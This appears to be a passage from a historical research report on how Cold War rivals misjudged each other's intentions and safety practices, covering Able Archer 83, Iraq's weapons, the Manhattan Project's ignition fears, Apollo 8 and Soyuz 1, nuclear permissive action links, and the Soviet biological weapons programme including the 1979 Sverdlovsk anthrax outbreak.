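In November 1983 the NATO allies held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used new message formats and moved imaginary forces through several stages of alert. It also followed a larger series of exercises in which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During Able Archer, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the activity, but when his commander asked whether to raise the real alert level, he said the evidence did not justify it.

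An American alert might have looked to Soviet observers like what they were watching for. Perroots himself came to think so. In January 1989, as he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he asked in a memorandum circulated within the government what would have happened if the air force had responded in kind. He had learned nothing new about Soviet movements. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) attributes his change of mind to Gordievsky, who reported seeing an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November and concluded that the KGB feared the countdown to war might have begun.

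American officials disagreed about how seriously to take Gordievsky. Some suspected the British, who passed on his reports, of trying to soften Reagan's rhetoric. In May 1984 an intelligence estimate denied that Soviet leaders saw any real danger of imminent conflict. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later said that Reagan had regarded the Soviets as either oddly paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and felt free to ignore them either way. But a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them. In June 1984 he read a CIA memorandum on Soviet war preparations and called the events "really scary". Gordievsky's reports probably made Soviet fear more believable in Washington, but the documents do not show how much of Reagan's concern came from them.

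Perroots's memorandum led the president's advisory board, the same body that had asked for Team B, to investigate. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports the board's 1990 findings, which drew on more than 75 interviews and a search of American intelligence files. The board found that the Soviets had flown more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, grounded other flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put the relationship "on a hair trigger". It called it a grave error to assume that, because Americans knew the United States would not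 start a war, Soviet leaders knew it too.

Miles rejects the conclusion that there was a near miss, arguing that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, knew it was watching an exercise. He draws on East German and Czechoslovak archives and interviews with former Soviet officers. An East German report written before the exercise described the script accurately and explained that the scenario did not reflect how NATO saw the real situation. East Germany's well-placed spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. A Soviet general said his side was monitoring NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order to fire.

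Soviet leaders did not behave as if they feared an attack. The Politburo, which ran the country, held an emergency meeting on 2 September 1983, after the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Miles adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which would have been the most dangerous moment if the exercise had been cover for an attack. However, the board dated the end of the flight ban to 10 November, which makes this point less certain.

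Miles thinks RYAN could hardly have driven Moscow to the brink of war, because it was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. He also notes that nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in the archives. A letter reproduced in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) criticises the board for accepting a story about American crews practising with dummy warheads without establishing when this had happened.

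Miles's evidence bears more directly on what Soviet leaders thought, since the board worked almost entirely from Western records. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. In February 1984 a confidential Soviet military journal quoted the defence minister as saying it was becoming harder to tell NATO exercises from real deployments. Soviet officials seem to have feared what American weapons might eventually make possible, and some local commanders took precautions, but there is little evidence that anyone in the Politburo expected an attack that week. The board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

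American agencies quietly revised their view in 1988, five years after the Able Archer exercise. The public saw the board's report only in 2015, and Miles published his rebuttal in 2020. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department has since removed 15 pages about the exercise, including the text of Perroots's memorandum, from its official history.

### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

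Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq was still years from a nuclear weapon. After the war, a defector and United Nations inspectors exposed a far larger programme than the agencies had suspected. Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. It had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel.

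Iraq made matters worse that summer by secretly destroying undeclared chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present or proper records. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to a much larger biological weapons programme than it had declared. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but the admission had shown analysts that Iraq lied, which made it easy to disbelieve him. When the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the agencies lost their best source.

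In October 2002 a new American estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It predicted that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The nuclear judgment was based mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Much of the biological judgment was based on the claims of one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories. CIA officers did not question him in person until 2004.

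Several agencies dissented on particular points. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary artillery rockets. Their department still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that it was. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building small unmanned aircraft to spread germs. No agency dissented from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

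The Silberman-Robb commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the intelligence failure, traced part of it to 1991 in its *Report to the President* (2005). Analysts who had missed one hidden programme were determined not to miss another. They came to assume that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and in effect required proof that it did not. They also interpreted ambiguous evidence as support for that assumption. Satellite photographs seemed to show more tanker trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites, but part of the increase came from satellites photographing those sites more often.

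In Britain, Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found the same habit. It described assessments coloured by "over-reaction to previous errors" and warned that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom. It did not find that officials had deliberately distorted the intelligence.

The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, explained the other half of the mistake. Its *Comprehensive Report* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical weapons. Saddam wanted to satisfy inspectors so that economic sanctions would end, but he also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to believe that he might still have the weapons. Western analysts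 assumed that a leader with nothing to hide would prove it, and gave little thought to the possibility that Saddam had disarmed but was afraid to show it.

Analysts were more accurate about what Saddam wanted than about what weapons he had. Duelfer's group concluded that he hoped to resume some programmes once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan. Treating that ambition as evidence of an existing stockpile was a serious mistake. The evidence analysts had in 2002 did not prove that Iraq had disarmed, but it did not justify how confidently they said it hadn't, either.

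A partial correction came before the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also thought the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Duelfer's report came out eighteen months after the invasion and two years after the estimate.

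### Correcting a belief about intentions

In 1961, a photograph of an empty field was evidence against the missile gap, because a missile force needs launch sites. Beliefs about intentions seldom lead to predictions that firm. A rival that does not attack may be peaceful, or it may be waiting for a better moment. A government might build bomb shelters because it expects an attack or because it plans one. Even a correct judgment can become outdated when leaders change, as happened when Gorbachev took office in 1985.

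Most of the people who changed these estimates had some access to the other side. Defectors provided such access, but unreliably. Few people believed Kamel when he truthfully said that Iraq's weapons had been destroyed, yet many believed Curveball's invented account of laboratories. Gordievsky honestly described the mood inside the KGB, but he may have misread the telegram on which the most dramatic account of 1983 depends.

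Inspectors and well-placed spies did better because they could check evidence beyond one person's word. If Miles is right, Soviet access to NATO's plans and communications is one reason Able Archer did not become a crisis. The inspectors in Iraq were correcting the nuclear estimate within months, but the governments that had decided on war did not wait for them to finish.

Leaders also tried to judge one another in person. Records posted by the National Security Archive show that Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were scared of the United States and wanted to go "face to face" with them to find out. He met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, and they jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Such meetings can mislead, as Hitler's assurances misled Chamberlain. Reagan and Gorbachev later tested their impressions with treaties and inspections.

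Duelfer's investigators were able to correct the estimate about Iraq only because the invasion had removed Saddam from power, which let them search the sites, read the government's files and question him in custody.

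## Did fear of a rival lead people to accept greater technical risks?

Scientists and engineers can face the trade-off between safety and winning that the race models describe, and their beliefs about a rival can affect how much danger they accept. People in the American atomic bomb project and the race to the Moon made safety decisions while worrying about a rival. Some of them later gave reasons for those decisions that documents from the time only partly support.

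### The fear of a German bomb

German scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, in 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to powerful bombs and that Germany had already begun research. Roosevelt appointed a committee, but by November 1941 the government had spent only about $300,000. The full programme, the Manhattan Project, began in August 1942.

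By then American scientists believed that Germany was between six months and three years ahead. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, considers their fear reasonable. Germany had kept Werner Heisenberg, perhaps the best physicist in Europe, and had captured the continent's only working plant for heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. But German scientists had decided in June 1942 that separating bomb-grade uranium was too difficult in wartime, and had turned to reactors for ships.

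In December 1942 the committee in charge of the American atomic bomb project told senior officials that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, but admitted that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation" (*Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, National Security Archive, 1942).

The committee mostly proposed to save time by risking money. It recommended a programme costing about $400 million that included pursuing three ways of making bomb material at the same time. Work on a 4,600-stage uranium plant would start before engineers had finished a ten-stage trial version. The committee was more careful about reactors, which it thought might need an isolated site to protect people living nearby. It mentioned a "very slight" chance that the reactor process could destroy all life over a large area, and asked the government to take on the contractors' liability.

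Two weeks before the report, physicists in Chicago had started the world's first reactor under the stands of a university football ground rather than wait for a site outside the city to be ready. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, later wrote that he had not asked the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. Fear of Germany probably led Compton to accept a greater risk, although the physicists had good reason to trust their controls.

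### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicist Edward Teller raised a much larger danger in 1942. A fission bomb would be hot enough to make some light atomic nuclei fuse, which releases more energy. If the nitrogen in the air fused quickly enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb's design at Los Alamos, took the problem to Compton.

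Compton's answer is known only from later accounts. Nautilus reports that, in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, he called even "the slavery of the Nazis" preferable to a risk of ending mankind. Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Suppose the bomb would cut the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points. Taken literally, a limit of three in a million on the chance of extinction then implies that extinction is about 33,000 times worse than a Nazi victory. If Compton remembered the conversation correctly, fear of a rival did not make him reckless about this danger.

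The figure of three in a million is doubtful. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, treated three in a million as a probability that the scientists had calculated. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical work, replied that ignition was "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Soon after the war, according to Time, he had told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely".

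A calculation of this kind could not have supported so small a number anyway, because the calculation might be wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the chance of ignition in those cases is 1%. Mistakes alone then contribute a risk of one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in 2010 about fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth.

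The best-known calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. A nuclear fire can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss is radiation from fast-moving electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared the gain and the loss at each temperature.

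They did not know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse, so they deliberately assumed a rate that was probably far too high. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

Here a worst-case assumption was useful because the physicists got a reassuring answer even when they exaggerated the danger. Assuming the worst about Germany could not provide the same reassurance. It could justify an American programme as insurance, but it could not show how far the Germans had got.

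The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote another report in 1943, but he has seen only references to it. The 1946 report may not show exactly what the physicists knew before the test. It ends by calling for more work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In October 1945, Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks were greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations. But Teller was trying to show that a much larger bomb would be safe, so he had a motive to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty.

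### After the German reason had gone

In late 1943 the United States created Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies to find out how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. On 25 November 1944 its advance party entered Strasbourg, where several German physicists worked. The physicists it captured revealed little, but their letters and papers showed that as late as August the Germans had only recently begun reactor experiments and had separated no significant amount of bomb-grade uranium. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, thought the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

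Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organiser, was convinced that the Germans were behind in the race for the bomb. He recalled telling Eisenhower's chief of staff that the army could take another two years to win if it needed to. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, was more guarded. In March 1945 he wrote that the evidence "tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us". He sounded more certain in his memoirs.

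Some doubt remained after Strasbourg. On 18 December an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and orders to kill him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg decided it was not.

Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, argues that the British had known for well over a year that Germany would have no bomb and let the Americans keep working without telling them. If so, the estimate could have been corrected much earlier. Preston (2017) holds that the Allies did not know until shortly before Germany surrendered. This fits the American records better, but those records could not show what the British withheld.

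Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned theirs, he resigned and returned to England, as he recounts in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, but nearly everyone else stayed.

By then the leaders had other uses for the bomb. In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that it might "perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In April 1945, Groves described the bomb as a way to win the war more quickly and keep the American lead in atomic weapons, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). The members of Alsos had expected to go home, but in January 1945 the government gave them more staff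 and equipment, and they began keeping German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands.

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany's defeat. President Truman was to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam the next day. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the scientists had been under "incredible pressure" to finish before that meeting. The project's weather forecaster had preferred other dates, and thunderstorms delayed the shot by an hour and a half. Rain could have brought radioactive dust down on people nearby, so the project took a safety risk to meet a diplomatic deadline.

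The rival in that deadline was the Soviet Union, which American officials assumed was years away from a bomb. The German threat could no longer explain the hurry. The officials wanted to have the weapon while they bargained with Stalin and fought Japan.

If Compton's limit on the ignition risk depended on the danger from Germany, the limit should have become much stricter after Strasbourg. The scientists at Trinity seem to have treated ignition as settled. Fermi's colleagues took it as a joke when he offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy New Mexico or the world. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited when he saw how long the flash lasted. They went ahead because they believed their physics, which makes this a poor example of fear of a rival overriding a known danger.

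### Apollo 8

In December 1968 Apollo 8 carried three Americans into orbit around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, a rocket that had vibrated badly in its previous test. Apollo 8 had no lunar lander, so its crew lacked the refuge that the Apollo 13 crew used to survive an explosion in 1970. The Apollo 8 crew also depended on one engine to leave lunar orbit.

According to The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history*, the CIA thought in April 1968 that Soviet cosmonauts would probably fly around the Moon in 1969. The agency considered the second half of 1968 the earliest possible time, because the uncrewed Zond test craft were still having problems.

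Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, recalled a more urgent warning in his memoirs. He wrote that his superior, Deke Slayton, told him in early August that the CIA had just learned of a Soviet plan to fly around the Moon before the end of the year. If Slayton was relying on the April estimate, somebody had turned the earliest date into the expected one. But the CIA may have had newer information. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the CIA regularly briefed James Webb, NASA's administrator, on Soviet plans for a lunar mission by the end of 1968.

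In October 1968 Carl Duckett, the CIA's science chief, wrote that the probable flight was "a result of the direct intelligence support" his analysts had given NASA. Duckett was listing his staff's achievements, so he had a reason to overstate their influence.

NASA's own papers suggest that delays to the lander led to the decision to fly to the Moon without it. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, had considered such a flight in the spring. NASA's official history, *Chariots for Apollo*, describes how inspectors found many faults in the first lander meant to carry a crew, and by August managers knew it would not be ready that year. Without a new plan, NASA would have had a working command module and nothing useful to do with it, while President Kennedy's deadline of landing by the end of 1969 drew closer. Low therefore proposed going to the Moon without the lander.

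Neither NASA's official records of the decision nor Low's diary mentions a Soviet flight around the Moon. Secrecy may explain why they omit the CIA's reports, but newspapers had covered the Zond test in March, which Low could have mentioned. These omissions are not conclusive, because Low once had his assistant destroy a memo without keeping a copy.

NASA's choice of route is better evidence. The Soviets planned to loop around the Moon and come straight back, and a similar flight would have been enough to beat them. NASA instead chose to enter lunar orbit, which was more dangerous but let its teams practice the navigation and communication they would need for a landing.

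NASA also kept some checks. Webb withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit in October. His successor, Thomas Paine, approved the flight in November. Zond 5 had flown around the Moon without a crew in September, and NASA acknowledges that this "may have provided additional pressure", though it could not have influenced Low in August.

The race was the reason for the deadline, but NASA changed the mission because the lander was late. The intelligence probably made it easier to approve a plan that NASA already wanted, and it later gave participants a more dramatic story.

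### Voskhod 1 and Soyuz 1

The clearest case of competition adding danger is Voskhod 1, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1964. NASA had announced Gemini, a spacecraft for two people, and Soviet engineers got ahead of it by fitting three cosmonauts into a craft designed for one. To make room, they left out the ejection seat and the crew's spacesuits. They made only one test flight without a crew, six days before the crewed launch.

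Later accounts disagree on whether Khrushchev demanded the flight or the designer Sergei Korolev offered it. Either way, there was no pressing engineering reason to put three people in that cabin. The men returned safely, but in 1971 three cosmonauts without suits died when their Soyuz spacecraft lost its air. The Soviets were right about Gemini, so a more accurate estimate of their rival would not have removed the temptation to take the risk.

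Vladimir Komarov launched alone in Soyuz 1, a new type of spacecraft, on 23 April 1967. A second craft was due to meet his in orbit the next day, but one of his solar panels failed to open and mission control called off the second launch. Komarov died on landing when his parachutes failed.

All three uncrewed test flights had gone wrong, according to Vice, but most of the officials who reviewed the craft voted to fly a crew. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the only dissenter was I. S. Prudnikov, who was worried about the heat shield.

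The Space Review concludes that Komarov's craft was plainly not ready. It blames the programme's management culture and the wish to mark several anniversaries in 1967 and regain the Soviet lead in space. Komarov himself was pressing for crewed flights as soon as possible, according to Smithsonian Magazine's account of notes by the chief designer, Vasily Mishin. The notes cast doubt on a popular story that Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the defence industry, threatened to strip a reluctant Komarov of his medals and rank. Flight transcripts also contradict tales of Komarov raging at the controllers as he fell, and The Space Review describes him as calm throughout.

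The Soviets had reason to feel behind. The United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions since the last crewed Soviet flight, in March 1965. But no American was about to fly in April 1967, because a launch-pad fire had killed three astronauts in January and grounded Apollo. Competition made Soviet leaders want a success, but the anniversaries better explain why they could not wait a few months for another test.

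Another test flight without a crew would probably have saved Komarov. Researchers still dispute why his parachute jammed, but in both main explanations the second spacecraft had the same fault and its crew would have died too, so flying either craft empty should have exposed the problem. After the crash, the Soviet Union sent nobody into space for eighteen months, a far longer delay than a test would have caused.

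Soviet managers were more cautious the following year. In November 1968, a month before Apollo 8, another uncrewed Zond flew around the Moon, but it lost cabin pressure and crashed on its return. NASA launched Apollo 8's crew on the third Saturn V to fly, while the Soviets waited for a Zond flight without serious faults and never sent cosmonauts to the Moon.

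## How well did Cold War rivals judge each other's safety practices?

Soviet and American space managers mainly put their own crews at risk, but careless handling of nuclear or biological weapons could kill people in other countries. Each superpower therefore had a reason to find out how the other guarded, stored and worked on these weapons. Both misjudged the other's practices at times, and their worst mistakes concerned biological weapons programs, which outsiders could see very little of.

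### Locks and guards

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States had placed thousands of warheads in Europe, some for allied forces to fire, and it feared that a rogue officer or a frightened ally might use one without permission. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to fit the locks to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American troops.

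For nuclear safety, the Soviet Union relied mainly on keeping warheads away from the soldiers who would fire them. According to Podvig (2025), a branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took charge of the warheads in 1958 and held them in its own storage sites. Soviet bombers did not wait on alert with nuclear weapons, and early ballistic missiles stood on duty without their warheads. American bombers flew patrols carrying nuclear weapons for much of the 1960s, and crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. An American who judged Soviet safety by counting coded locks would have thought it poor and overlooked the separate storage of warheads, which was safer than flying them on patrol.

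American intelligence knew at least part of this. In March 1963 a source told the CIA (1963) that the KGB guarded the nuclear depots and escorted warheads in specially equipped railway cars to the units that would use them. The source was right that the Soviet Union kept its warheads under central control, but said the KGB had the main role, which Podvig assigns to the defence ministry. The report described only the normal routine. In autumn 1962, Soviet forces had taken warheads for short-range weapons to Cuba, and American officials did not learn of them for about thirty years.

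Soviet analysts could read about the locks on American nuclear weapons but had little chance of learning whether crews used them properly, which even Americans still dispute. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, later said that the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros for years, but the Air Force denied it.

Central custody also depended on the Soviet state holding together. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in 1990 Soviet officials ridiculed the idea that they could lose control of a nuclear weapon but were quietly taking steps to prevent it. The physicist Roald Sagdeyev told the paper that the computers behind Soviet nuclear command came "from the Stone Age", though he worried less about short-range weapons because their warheads were usually stored away from the launchers. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CIA doubts Russia nuclear security* (1996) reported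 that by 1996 the CIA thought the Russian system was under stress "that it was not designed to withstand". An estimate of Soviet custody that was accurate in 1985 would have been out of date by 1996.

### Helping a rival to be safer

American officials had a selfish reason to want better Soviet locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. They also had reasons to hesitate to help. Explaining a lock might reveal how to defeat it, or reveal something about the weapon itself. A rival that trusted its locks might also give its troops more weapons. If locks cut the chance of misuse by two-thirds for each weapon, but the rival then gave its troops four times as many weapons, the total danger would rise by a third.

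The United States nevertheless let the Soviet Union know about the locks in the early 1960s. It refused similar help to China in the 1990s, even though the Soviet Union had been a far more dangerous enemy. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the early locks were simple, so describing the idea gave Soviet engineers most of the help they needed. Later safety devices were more complicated and closely tied to the design of the warhead, so sharing them would have required specialists from both countries to work together and trust each other with sensitive details.

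Trust between rivals is slow to build. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science and safety that was eager to learn. Chinese and American weapons laboratories began working together in the 1990s but stopped at the end of the decade amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. The two countries later opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that competition has since derailed official cooperation, though experts met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

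Ding's argument rests on few cases, and political suspicion clearly mattered in the Chinese case. But his distinction between simple ideas and complicated devices is useful because it suggests what rivals can share before they trust each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI and suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical methods.

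### A treaty without inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and over the next few years the United States destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the original British draft.

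A few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. Several factories could have started producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. The Soviet Union continued the programme for as long as it was a party to the treaty.

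Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the programme's expansion largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, where Soviet science had fallen far behind. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Both men had a stronger case if the United States was cheating.

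In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small team around former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that American weapons work continued. In Zilinskas's account, one version of this belief was that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. Visiting a closed laboratory could not disprove this, just as photographs of empty fields could not disprove the American theory that Soviet missiles were hidden in barns. The belief also fairly described what the Soviet Union itself was doing.

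Zilinskas suspects mirror imaging as well. In 1970 an American military journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", germs or chemicals that would harm only some populations. In the Soviet Union, such an article would usually have meant the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same was true in the United States.

### Did American deception feed the belief?

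The United States may have encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the army used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon ended the offensive programme, the agent passed on messages saying it continued in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the government stopped the deception by the middle of that year, before the convention existed.

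Raymond Garthoff, the former CIA estimator who checked Team B's claims, raised the problem in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), and Leitenberg and Zilinskas examined it in their 2012 history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes them calling the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. They also wrote that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

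Two years later, after interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded more firmly that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He noted that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme, and that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention the false messages. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, however, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Zilinskas did not include the deception among the six causes he listed in 2016.

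The programme's supporters had strong motives of their own, and the work continued for twenty years even though nobody found the American sites it was supposed to match. The deception probably reinforced a convenient belief rather than creating it, but nobody can rule out a larger effect until the Russian military archives open.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported that a germ accident had killed thousands of people in the Soviet Union. The CIA had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), where it suspected that the army had a biological weapons institute. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) follows the debate over the cause through declassified documents. At first, CIA analysts thought the evidence was too thin to blame the institute. They in effect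 assumed that their rival was careful, remarking that it would be surprising if Soviet scientists were working with a germ for which they had no effective vaccine or antidote.

More reports appeared early in 1980, now mentioning anthrax, a bacterial disease of livestock that can kill people who inhale its spores. Analysts re-examined satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit by the defence minister. They concluded that the site had released anthrax spores into the air. But people had kept dying for nearly two months, and doctors believed that inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within days, so the analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle.

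Soviet officials blamed meat for all the deaths. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and vets had reported sick livestock before doctors reported sick people. In 1988 Soviet doctors reported 96 cases, 79 from eating infected meat and 17 from skin contact, with 64 deaths.

The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was sceptical because the CIA's sources were mostly second-hand and gave no sign of the form of anthrax that the American theory required. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped to discredit another American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States, and called the meat explanation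 "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of the disease. He told a Senate hearing much the same in 1989.

Each of Meselson's doubts was reasonable, but the people whose account he was judging had chosen the evidence, and no independent scientist had yet been to the city. He knew this and kept asking to go.

### What the map showed

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson got permission to investigate the outbreak on site. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes his team's two visits, in June 1992 and August 1993. Local officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers worked from a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, from gravestones, from autopsy notes that local pathologists had kept, and from interviews with families and survivors. They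 identified 66 people who had died of anthrax and 11 who had survived it.

Most of the victims lived or worked in the south of the city. The researchers worked out where 66 of the 77 patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. They placed 57 of them in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

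The researchers dated the exposure from the cases of five patients who lived and worked outside the strip. The five were army reservists who had attended classes inside it, and the classes began on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day. During the rest of April, fewer than 2% of wind reports came from that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

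Infected meat would have made people ill wherever they bought and ate it, so it could hardly explain why the cases fell in a strip downwind of a military laboratory. The researchers concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April. They also explained the late deaths. The longest incubation among the fatal cases was 43 days, consistent with experiments showing that spores can survive for weeks in the lungs of monkeys.

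| Question | American analysts, 1979–1986 | Soviet officials, 1980–1988 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the outbreak? | An accident at a military laboratory | Infected animals and meat | An accident at a military laboratory |
| How did the victims catch it? | By breathing spores at first, then from meat | From meat or skin contact | Almost all by breathing spores |
| How many died? | 40–60 in the first reports, up to 2,000 in later ones | 64 | At least 66 |
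| How much escaped? | Up to 10 kg or more | Nothing | Disputed |

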